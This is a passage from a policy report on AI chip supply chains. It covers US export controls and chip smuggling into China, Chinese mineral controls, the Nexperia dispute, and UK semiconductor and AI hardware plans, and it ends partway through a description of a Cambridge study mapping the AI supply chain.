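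The rule may already be affecting the chip rental market. Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is weak evidence, because it covers only a month and other factors could explain a 7 per cent drop.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has offset a large part of the controls' effect, though exactly how much is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute at the median, and most of it at the top of the range.

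Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, one based on court cases and press investigations and the other on reports about the black market there. Public allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many other shipments have presumably gone unnoticed. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

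Other estimates fall in the same range. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

Trade statistics offer a rough check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion discrepancy, but so could ordinary differences in how two customs services record a shipment that passes through a third country.

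### Reversals on permitted sales

American policy on legal sales has changed several times. NVIDIA designed the H20, a weakened accelerator, to comply with the 2023 rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. The government relented in July, but by then Beijing had begun to discourage its companies from buying the H20, and sales did not recover as NVIDIA had hoped.

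On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip that the United States has ever approved for sale there. The licensing rule followed in January 2026. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* estimates that the rule's cap would allow up to 900,000 H200-equivalents. That is more than twice CNAS's average estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and about equal to Epoch AI's estimate.

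China again delayed the sales. According to the Institute for Progress, NVIDIA had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals. In mid-March, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the approvals had come and production would restart. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) nevertheless found that NVIDIA was in retreat in June and that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market. In November, the United States tightened the rules again, this time on rented chips.

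These reversals make the controls harder to evaluate. A Chinese company planning a data centre has to guess what both governments will allow in two years, and domestic chips look safer however the policy changes. The United States therefore suffers much of the harm of a strict policy, in lost sales and a stronger Huawei, even while it permits exports.

### China's controls on minerals

China has answered American chip controls with controls on metals, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Its main measures are these:

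| Announced | Measure | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | None |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Until 27 November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | None |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Until 10 November 2026 |

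The gallium and germanium controls raised prices outside China but did not stop chip production. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both metals would reduce US output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent of the economy. American buyers also got metal through other countries.

The rare-earth licences of April 2025 had a much stronger effect. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about 74 per cent lower than a year before. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets, and several European suppliers stopped production lines. Carmakers held only small stocks, and very few firms outside China could make the magnets.

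SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume NVIDIA's sales to China to get the rare earths flowing again. In May, Washington had also told the three big suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. It withdrew that order in early July as part of the same truce. The ban lasted about five weeks, far too short to show whether it would have worked.

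The measures of 9 October 2025 were the most ambitious. They would have required a Chinese licence for certain goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed licence applications case by case if they were connected with advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses. The measures closely copied the American foreign direct product rule and could have given Beijing a say in sales of ASML's machines, which contain rare-earth magnets.

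President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff in response. He and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and both sides backed down. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by firms on the Entity List. China also suspended the ban on gallium and germanium sales to American buyers.

Neither suspension affected the older licence requirements, so Beijing could still slow or refuse individual shipments during the truce. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. Beijing would then decide whether to renew the truce or let the October measures and the ban apply, so a manufacturer planning for 2027 had good reason to treat both as real risks.

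China is also vulnerable to shocks in the supply of semiconductors, and *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. This shared vulnerability helps explain why neither government has been willing to cut the other off completely.

### The Nexperia dispute

In October 2025, a shortage of chips that cost a few cents each stopped car production in North America. The chips came from Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple transistors and diodes for switching and regulating current. Chipmakers have made such parts for decades, and a modern car contains hundreds of them.

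Nexperia belongs to a Chinese company, Wingtech, which the United States had put on its Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. It said it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and an Amsterdam court suspended him a week later. The government acted one day after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, but Dutch ministers denied that the United States had pressed them to act.

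China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70 per cent of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban stopped those chips from leaving China. Honda halted production at its plant in Mexico on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost at about 150 billion yen, roughly $1 billion.

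Other companies make parts equivalent to Nexperia's, but carmakers test and approve each component for each use, which takes months. Nexperia also sold over 100 billion parts a year, more than its rivals had the spare capacity to replace. In supply-chain terms, Honda's Mexican plant had a time-to-survive of about three weeks and a far longer time-to-recover.

The Dutch government had authority over the head office, but China had authority over the packaging plant, so the head office could dismiss an executive but could not get chips out of the factory. Beijing began to allow exports again in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The company remained divided, and its European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in a dispute over payment and control. Honda paused some plants in Japan and China around the new year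 because it was still short of chips.

A ranking of chips by sophistication or spending would have put Nexperia's near the bottom, but reviewers might have noticed the company's importance if they had asked carmakers which parts they could not replace within a month. A shortage of cheap power components could delay new racks of accelerators in the same way.

### Time gained and substitution

Supporters of the American controls believe the controls gain time by keeping China short of compute during an important period. Critics believe the controls lead Chinese companies to build their own supply chain sooner than they otherwise would. Both effects can happen at once, so the question is which is larger, and for how long.

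Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would import 5 million H100-equivalents a year and make 1 million if there were no controls. Controls stop the imports, and the protected market helps domestic firms make 3 million. Chinese production has tripled, as the critics predicted, but China gets only half as much new compute as it would have without controls. Controls reduce China's supply until the extra production makes up for the lost imports, which in this example happens when domestic output reaches 6 million.

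The best evidence that the controls gained time is that Chinese production is still so small after four years. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites this as a reason to keep the controls. Chinese developers have also struggled with the substitutes. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to NVIDIA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years.

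Critics can point to Huawei's rapid growth. Its AI chip revenue rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum of when China could do without foreign suppliers. Huawei expected about $12 billion for all of 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Futurum thinks China could do without foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028, years before Epoch AI expects it to come close to doing so.

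Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Revenue shows that Chinese customers are buying Huawei's chips, as the critics predicted, but not how much computing they get for the money or how many of the chips contain TSMC dies and Korean memory from the stockpile. On those points Epoch AI's detailed count is more convincing, at least up to 2028.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese engineers have since overcome the problems that made DeepSeek fail. Each such project also exposes faults that Huawei can fix, much as NVIDIA improved its software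 by working with leading AI companies.

An essay published by Project Syndicate in March 2025 argued that the controls had been ineffective and might have accelerated Chinese innovation. It cited SMIC's "7 nm" chip and DeepSeek's cheap, capable models. It also noted that DeepSeek relied on a substantial number of smuggled chips. The smuggling supports the complaint that the controls were poorly enforced at least as well as it supports the claim about innovation.

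Nobody can settle the argument by observation, because we can't see how China would have developed without the controls. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't help much either. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls began, and demand for accelerators then surged worldwide, so Huawei's sales would have grown in any case. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, and in 2025 and 2026 it held back imports that the United States was willing to allow, so some of the substitution is Beijing's own choice.

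Huawei's phone business is the closest thing to a test case. In 2020 the United States cut the company off from TSMC, which had been making "5 nm" phone processors for it. Huawei had no comparable replacement for three years, then returned with a "7 nm" chip made by SMIC, an older generation than the one it had lost. The cut-off set Huawei back several years, but it also gave SMIC a large and determined customer that had little reason to accept SMIC's higher costs before 2020.

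Memory chips provide another partial comparison. Chinese makers of ordinary memory had a record year in 2026, while HBM remained a problem. This is only weak evidence that controls work on the hardest products, because the storage chip maker YMTC thrived despite being on the Entity List since 2022, and HBM would have been difficult for a newcomer even without controls.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the controls gain time in the supply of compute until about 2028, but there is much less evidence about the 2030s. The hardware gap also does not carry over fully to AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind NVIDIA's, but that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. Both gaps partly predate the controls, so their size does not measure what the controls achieved.

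### Whether the controls make AI safer

Slowing a rival makes AI safer only if the leading country uses the extra time to reduce risks, or if the delay keeps careless actors from getting a dangerous capability until others have prepared for it. The estimates above concern chips and test scores and don't measure accidents, misuse or the quality of safety work.

The most relevant evidence comes from July 2026, when British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to let anyone download it within days. If the chip controls helped cause the lag, they gave defenders some extra months to fix weaknesses before attackers could get a model comparable to the frontier ones for free. But the test can't show why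 K3 was behind, and GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, was writing working attacks on Firefox by October.

Chip controls also don't require any developer to behave safely. A Chinese developer with fewer chips has no added duty to test its models, and may have less computing power to spare for testing. These rules don't limit American developers. A larger lead may make the world safer if American developers use it to slow down and test more, but it may not if they train the next model sooner instead.

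The controls may make oversight harder. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are. Smuggled chips have no accurate ownership records, and Huawei's growing output adds accelerators that only China can count. An agreement between the two governments could solve this, but each new restriction makes one harder to negotiate.

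The US government has been willing to trade the controls away, which is another problem for anyone who sees them as a safety measure. In 2025 it eased limits on accelerators and design software while trying to secure supplies of rare earths. The bargain may have made sense for American industry, but AI risk had not fallen in the meantime.

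## The United Kingdom from the ten-year AI plan to the AI Hardware Plan

The United Kingdom has no fab that can make an AI accelerator, and no British company sells EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging in large quantities. The country's AI data centres run mostly on imported chips. British governments have published several plans for AI, chips and computing since 2021, and the first included a promise to review supply chains.

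### The review promised in 2021

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". It has three parts, on investing in AI, spreading its benefits and governing it. Its summary table of planned actions includes a review of the UK's "international and domestic approach to semiconductor supply chains", scheduled for the "next 12 months and beyond".

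The table lists the review of semiconductor supply chains in its investment column, next to research funding, scholarships and trade deals. The governance column for the same period covers technical standards, ethics guidance and international bodies. It also includes work with national security experts and researchers on how to "mitigate catastrophic risks", but the table doesn't connect those risks to chips.

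The strategy's chapter on compute describes the review as already under way and covering the whole semiconductor sector. It then raises the possibility of more support for chip designers. The chapter cites Graphcore, which made AI chips, and XMOS, which made chips for smart devices, as examples of British strength. It also calls access to compute "both a competitiveness and a security issue".

All this suggests that ministers wanted the review mainly to help British chip companies grow, and perhaps to keep AI developers supplied. There is no sign that they saw chips as a way to find out who was training powerful AI, or to limit that training. That idea was much less familiar in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

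The promise was also vague. The British strategy set no end date for the review and listed no questions for it to answer, whereas President Biden's order on supply chains, signed seven months earlier, gave officials 100 days and specified what they had to find out.

### Delay and the Newport Wafer Fab decision

The government took twenty months to publish a semiconductor strategy. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, which probably contributed to the delay. In November 2022, the House of Commons committee responsible for business and industry criticised the government for still having no strategy while other countries were investing heavily in chips. The MPs thought it unrealistic for Britain to build a complete supply chain of its own, and wanted ministers to support the country's existing strengths and work with allies on the rest.

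Ministers had meanwhile been deciding what to do about Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, the UK's largest chip plant. Nexperia, the Chinese-owned Dutch company whose chips ran short in 2025, had taken full control of the plant in July 2021. The National Security and Investment Act, which came fully into force six months later, lets ministers block or undo takeovers that threaten national security, including some completed before it took effect.

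On 16 November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the plant, the share it had acquired the year before. The main reasons ministers gave were that the plant might start making compound semiconductors again, and the know-how could then leave the country, and that its location could give Nexperia access to the expertise of other chip companies in South Wales. Vishay, an American manufacturer, bought the plant in 2024 for $177 million.

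The decision had little to do with AI, since Newport mostly made power chips for cars and other products. But it shows that a government can force the sale of a factory on its own territory and keep the factory in the country. The Dutch government had no such authority over the plant at issue in the later Nexperia dispute.

### The semiconductor strategy of 2023

The UK government's *National semiconductor strategy* (2023) followed in May 2023. It aimed to grow the British chip industry, reduce the risk of supply disruptions and protect national security. The government offered up to £200 million for 2023 to 2025 and up to £1 billion over a decade. At the exchange rate of the time, £1 billion was about 6 per cent of the cost of one $20 billion leading-edge fab and about a fortieth of what the United States had already set aside.

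Ministers argued that Britain should not compete on those terms. Companies had told them that the UK had better opportunities than advanced silicon manufacturing, so the strategy focuses on research, chip design and compound semiconductors.

The measures on supply were cheaper and less specific. The government planned to:

- publish guidance to help companies prepare for shortages;
- set up a forum where officials and industry could identify likely disruptions;
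- run a crisis exercise with critical sectors and their suppliers;
- work with other countries, including through the G7, to diversify supply;
- identify which critical supply chains a chip shortage was most likely to disrupt.

"Critical sectors" meant essential services, healthcare, critical national infrastructure and defence. Data centres did not officially become critical national infrastructure until September 2024, so a shortage of AI accelerators was not an obvious priority in 2023.

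The government does not appear to have published the 2021 review as a separate document. The 2023 strategy covers the same subject and is the closest thing to a published result. But it still lists identifying the supply chains most at risk as a future task, though a finished supply-chain review would have given at least a first answer. Officials may have looked at the industry in general without tracing its suppliers, or they may have traced them and kept the results confidential, which would be understandable given the commercial information involved. Either way, a British data-centre operator could not learn from the strategy which inputs the government was most worried about.

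### From chips to compute

British policy then focused more on getting enough computing power. An independent review of the country's compute needs came out in March 2023 and led to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI researchers. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed expanding AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The Compute Roadmap followed in July and set out how to provide the machines, sites and power.

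Public spending on the AIRR is now more than £1 billion. The government has also created AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps data-centre developers get electricity and planning permission. By June 2026 the government had counted £28 billion of confirmed private investment in these zones.

These plans bring compute to Britain without changing where the chips come from. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the best-known AIRR machine, uses 5,448 NVIDIA accelerators, each with about the same peak rate as an H100. Running at peak rate, it would take about three and a half months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could finish the same run in about a week.

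A data centre in Britain offers some security because it can keep running if deliveries of new chips stop. It is also easier to oversee than one abroad, because British inspectors can enter it. However, Britain will need to import more accelerators each year as it expands its data centres and replaces old chips, so a domestic building programme can increase its dependence on foreign hardware even while making existing services safer.

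### What the AI Hardware Plan pays for

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June 2026, tries to connect the two policies by using public spending on compute to help British chip companies. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, presented it as a choice between acting with ambition and remaining "dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere". The government put its value at over £1.1 billion. The main items are these:

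| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New AIRR supercomputer | £750 million |
| Investment in a venture fund for hardware companies | Up to £150 million |
| Research, prototypes and testing | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |
| Total | £1,118 million |

The supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of the total. Ministers described the £1.1 billion as "public and private investment", but the public money for these items alone adds up to that amount. The plan also points companies to a separate £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which can buy shares in them.

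The new supercomputer will be heterogeneous, meaning it will combine several kinds of chip. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips and £350 million is for the rest of the machine. The government planned to spend £150 million of the chip money through an advance market commitment and £250 million in a later round of buying.

A public research machine is a sensible place to try new chips, because a start-up has trouble persuading customers to rewrite their software for an unproven chip. Researchers on the new machine would do some of this rewriting and report faults, and the results would help the company convince its next customer.

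The sums are small by the AI industry's standards. At $1.30 to the pound, £750 million is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in nine days in the third quarter of 2026. The £400 million for specialised chips equals 1.4 per cent of the private investment in AI Growth Zones. British chips will therefore substantially reduce the country's dependence only if private data centres buy them too.

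Much of the remaining money is for turning ideas into products. The government wants to give small companies better access to design software and to the factories that make prototypes. It is also putting at least £20 million into the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can test new hardware on real AI tasks. The lab already had £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research.

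A shortage of engineers may slow all of this. The government expects the chip industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030 if it grows by 7 per cent a year. It plans to offer 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three academic years. Even if every student who received one joined the industry, and none would have done so otherwise, they would fill less than an eighth of the gap.

The plan's measures don't include a new supply-chain review. The government wants to reduce "exposure to critical supply-chain dependencies", but the plan doesn't rank those dependencies or estimate how long Britain could manage without each supplier.

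### Buying chips before they are ready

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that does not yet exist, or is not yet on sale, if it meets agreed conditions. In the best-known example, from 2009, Britain, four other governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses and in return agreed to sell later ones cheaply.

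The promise helps because a new chip can fail in two ways: it may not work, or it may work and find no buyers. Suppose a start-up needs £40 million to finish a chip that has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, there is a 50 per cent chance that customers will take the risk of trying it, in which case investors earn £120 million. The expected return is:

0.5 × 0.5 × £120 million = £30 million

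That is less than the £40 million cost, so investors stay away. Now suppose a government promises to be the first customer, and this raises the chance of finding other customers to 80 per cent:

0.5 × 0.8 × £120 million = £48 million

The investment is now worthwhile, although the chip is no more likely to work. Under a pure advance market commitment, the government pays nothing if the chip fails, whereas it would still have paid for a research grant.

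The government had planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026 but awarded it that December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) describes contracts worth £146.8 million with the British companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. All three are trying to run AI models faster or with less energy than GPUs do. Lumai, which grew out of research at the University of Oxford, does part of the arithmetic with light instead of electric currents.

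Unlike the vaccine scheme, which was open to any manufacturer whose product qualified, these contracts are for suppliers that ministers have already picked, so a better chip from a fourth company would have to wait for the £250 million round.

The government also owns shares in some of the companies it buys from. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in a funding round announced in August. In November it invested in Fractile together with the state-owned British Business Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Taxpayers will gain if the companies succeed, which is fair given the risk. But the state has a financial reason to judge their chips favourably, so it would be better for independent researchers to test the chips and publish the results.

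The money could have bought conventional chips. At $40,000 each, £146.8 million would pay for about 4,800 of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, excluding servers, cooling and networks. These would have roughly twice the peak computing power of Isambard-AI at the same numerical precision. If the new chips do worse than that, British researchers will lose computing power, though a successful chip industry might still justify the loss.

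### The plan under a new government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and quickly abolished the department that had written the plan. *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds had returned as business secretary and taken on science. Kendall left the government. *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (Civil Service World, 2026) described the change as a merger of the business and technology departments, with digital policy going to the culture department.

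The new government has kept the AI Hardware Plan. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the £1.1 billion total and the £750 million supercomputer in the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published on 8 December. He also announced £9.8 million for a machine at Durham University where companies can show their hardware to customers, and raised the new money for the Scaling Inference Lab to £25 million.

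Nearly half of the £300 million described as "delivered" consists of the contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, which the government had announced only two days earlier. Other parts are further along. Some 700 students have received bursaries, the number the plan intended for its first two academic years, and the Scaling Inference Lab is running real tasks on British hardware.

The reorganisation may affect a future supply-chain review more than it affects the spending. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The unit that screens foreign investments moved from the Cabinet Office to the new business department. The officials who know most about dangerous AI therefore no longer share a department with those who deal with chip companies.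 A review that covered both security of supply and oversight would need the two groups to work closely together.

### What Britain could withhold or offer

The government wants "strategic leverage" in the technologies that matter most to Britain's future, but in practice its leverage is modest. Researchers at Cambridge have found that UK policy names only a few of the country's positions in the chip supply chain.

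#### Arm

Arm is the most valuable company in the UK, and many advanced AI systems contain processors based on its technology. The Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for about £24 billion. SoftBank sold roughly a tenth of the shares in New York in 2023, after British ministers had tried to persuade it to list Arm in London.

Britain keeps legal powers over Arm despite the company's foreign ownership. Arm needs a British licence to export some of its most powerful processor designs. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm would not sell its best data-centre designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it had concluded that Britain and the United States would refuse permission. Britain can also intervene in a sale of Arm, as it did in April 2021 when it began a national security investigation of NVIDIA's proposed purchase.

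Using Arm to put pressure on other countries would be much harder. Existing customers already have the designs they licensed, and new customers have alternatives. Every threat to withhold Arm's technology would give foreign companies another reason to invest in RISC-V, so the UK's leverage would probably shrink each time it was used. The United States would often have a say as well, since Arm has large engineering teams there.

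Arm has also begun to produce its own chips, starting with a general-purpose processor for AI agents. This could bring more revenue to Britain than licence fees do. Physical chips are easier to count than designs, which would help anyone trying to track them. But Arm will need foundry capacity like any other chip company, and it will compete with some of its customers.

#### Hardware security

Britain has an unusual strength in processors that resist hacking. The government's main example is CHERI, a design that protects a computer's memory. Programs find data in memory by its address, and a faulty or malicious program can use an address that it should not. In a CHERI processor, each address comes with limits that the program can't widen. If a program may use 100 bytes of memory and tries to read the 101st, the processor stops it. Microsoft has said that errors of this kind account for about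 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixes.

CHERI gives Britain little to withhold. Researchers at the University of Cambridge developed it with an American institute, partly with US military funding, and published the design for anyone to use. Britain can still offer expertise and some influence over technical standards.

That expertise might be useful for overseeing AI. A location check on an accelerator depends on a secret key inside the chip, and an inspector who reads a record of a training run needs to know that nobody has changed it. Better memory protection would block some software attacks on the key and the record, though it would not stop someone from taking the chip apart. The government describes its £18 million research programme as cyber security work and has not linked it to such checks. Officials could probably adapt the programme for oversight more easily than any other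 item in the AI Hardware Plan.

The plan may also help with oversight by increasing the public supply of compute. The AI Security Institute needs a lot of compute to test models thoroughly, and Walter Goodwin, the founder of Fractile, expects it to be among the users of the new AIRR hardware.

#### Compound semiconductors

Compound semiconductors combine two or more elements, such as gallium and nitrogen, and can handle high voltages or produce light better than silicon. AI data centres use them in power converters and optical links. South Wales has a cluster of companies and research centres that work on them.

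This industry is useful but not a chokepoint, because American, European and Asian companies make similar products. Foreign companies also own some of the largest British plants, including Newport. Gallium comes almost entirely from China, so a Chinese export ban could hurt the British companies that use it long before Britain could hurt anyone by withholding its products.

#### Investment screening

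Britain has been most willing to use its power over takeovers. Besides the Newport decision, ministers in 2022 blocked a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a small maker of chip design software in Bristol. In its 2023 strategy, the government promised clearer guidance on which chip companies it considered sensitive.

Screening can keep technology away from a hostile buyer, but it doesn't help a company grow. Graphcore, an AI chip designer that the government praised in 2021, struggled to compete with NVIDIA. In 2024 it was bought by SoftBank, the Japanese group that also owns most of Arm. Japan is a close ally, so the government had little reason to block the sale, but Britain still lost its best-known independent AI chip company. The new plan's venture fund and early purchases are meant to give companies like Graphcore an alternative to being sold.

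### Specialise, build more at home or rely on allies

British ministers have proposed three responses to the country's dependence on foreign chips: specialising in a few strengths, building more "sovereign capability" (technology under national control) and coordinating with allies. The responses overlap, and the AI Hardware Plan contains elements of all three, but each protects Britain from a different danger.

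Specialising is the cheapest option. Britain can't afford to copy the whole supply chain, and a country that is very good at one indispensable thing can have more influence than one that is fairly good at many. The Netherlands has great influence over the chip industry because of ASML. But ASML took decades to reach that position, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that its EUV lithography would work.

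The current plan also seems too broad to be called specialised, since it covers AI processors, optical links, sensors and power electronics, along with quantum computing and hardware security. If the government divided its £120 million for innovation equally among the first four, each would get £30 million. That could help start-ups build prototypes, but it is very unlikely to create another ASML.

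The case for more capability at home is that customers of a foreign monopoly have to accept its prices and wait their turn. A British alternative to NVIDIA could help with both. Some new designs might also avoid the memory shortage. Fractile, for example, set out to do calculations inside the chip's own memory, which would reduce the need for HBM.

A British design would help much less in a serious crisis. If a blockade closed Taiwan's fabs, British accelerators made there would stop arriving, as would NVIDIA's. If the United States restricted supplies to Britain, British designers would still need American design software, and their foundry would still need American machines. The foreign direct product rule could also cover the finished chip. The plan reduces Britain's dependence on one company's designs but does little to reduce its dependence on foreign fabs and American technology.

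The government partly accepts this. It says that it will not try to "replicate every part of global supply chains", and it wants to give British companies access to a network of trusted foreign factories. In the 2023 strategy it went further and wrote that "no country will be able to achieve supply chain autonomy", which also suggests a need for allies.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity in November 2026. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

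The signatories agreed that protecting critical technology supply chains is a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) adds that they set out a common understanding of economic security.

The most detailed account of the declaration is 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. It explains that the declaration covers far more than accelerators. "Sensitive technology" includes software, materials, know-how, and the parts and raw materials needed to make a product. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and communications. The US State Department proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security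 centres, and technology security and resilience.

The declaration sets out principles and ways of working together. It contains no common list of controlled products and no binding system of export restrictions, as 凤凰网 points out. Britain therefore keeps control of its own export licences, but it has no guarantee of receiving chips in a shortage, because the other governments could sign the declaration and still keep scarce supplies at home.

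The group's members include the main suppliers of HBM, build-up film, photoresists and helium. But the first ten signatories did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which have the most direct authority over leading-edge fabrication and EUV machines, respectively. The Netherlands was expected to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy.

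China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI. Its reaction matters to Britain, which needs Chinese gallium and rare earths regardless of which agreements it signs. Britain's partners could help most by opening other sources of these metals and sharing stockpiles in an emergency.

Allied coordination is still the best of the three answers to a sudden loss of chips, because the factories are in other countries and Britain cannot replace them soon. To make it dependable, Britain would need specific promises, such as a share of a foundry's output in a crisis or joint reserves of materials. British negotiators would first have to know which inputs the country would run out of soonest, and a supply-chain review could identify them.

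## How national AI strategies compare on hardware dependence

Like Britain, some other countries plan for AI without listing the inputs it depends on. In November 2026 the University of Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project published *The invisible AI supply chain*, by Siyi Liu, Aleksei Turobov and three colleagues. They mapped the whole chain, from minerals to finished models, and compared it with government policies on AI. About a third of the chain did not appear in the policies.

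### How the Cambridge study works

The map has 14 layers. Most follow production, from raw materials and ultra-pure gases through wafers, chips and servers to trained models. Others, such as shipping routes and governance standards, apply across production stages. The layers contain 137 elements, each an input, service or condition that AI needs, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026) reports that the researchers split these into 351 sub-elements, the technical specifications that determine who can supply each element. They found nearly 800 suppliers in 56 countries and territories.

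Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, then worked out which elements each country takes part in. They call each of these a position and distinguish two kinds. A country has a headquarters-linked position if a company based there supplies the element, even if the company makes it abroad. It has a territorial position if the work happens on its soil, even if a foreign company owns the plant. Each element counts only once per country, so a country with six headquarters-linked positions and five territorial ones has nine positions in total if two elements appear in both groups.

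Swiss companies hold nine positions in the semiconductor supply chain, but only one involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through a company headquartered there and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Switzerland's government therefore has power mostly over head offices, while Vietnam's has power mostly over factories. The Nexperia dispute had a similar split, with the Netherlands in Switzerland's position and China in Vietnam's.

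The researchers read 117 policy documents from 43 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD. They recorded which elements each document names and sorted the ways the documents address them into six modes. The definitions below follow Liu and Turobov, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Mode | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Pays through subsidies, investment or purchases | Britain's new research supercomputer |
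| Restrict | Prohibits an activity or sets conditions on it | US export licences for accelerators |
| Monitor | Lists, surveys or assesses without placing a duty on companies | The US 100-day review of 2021 |
| Aspire | States a goal without a means of reaching it | Britain's aim to be a "global AI superpower" |
| Require | Imposes a duty, such as reporting | US rules that make foundries check chip designers |
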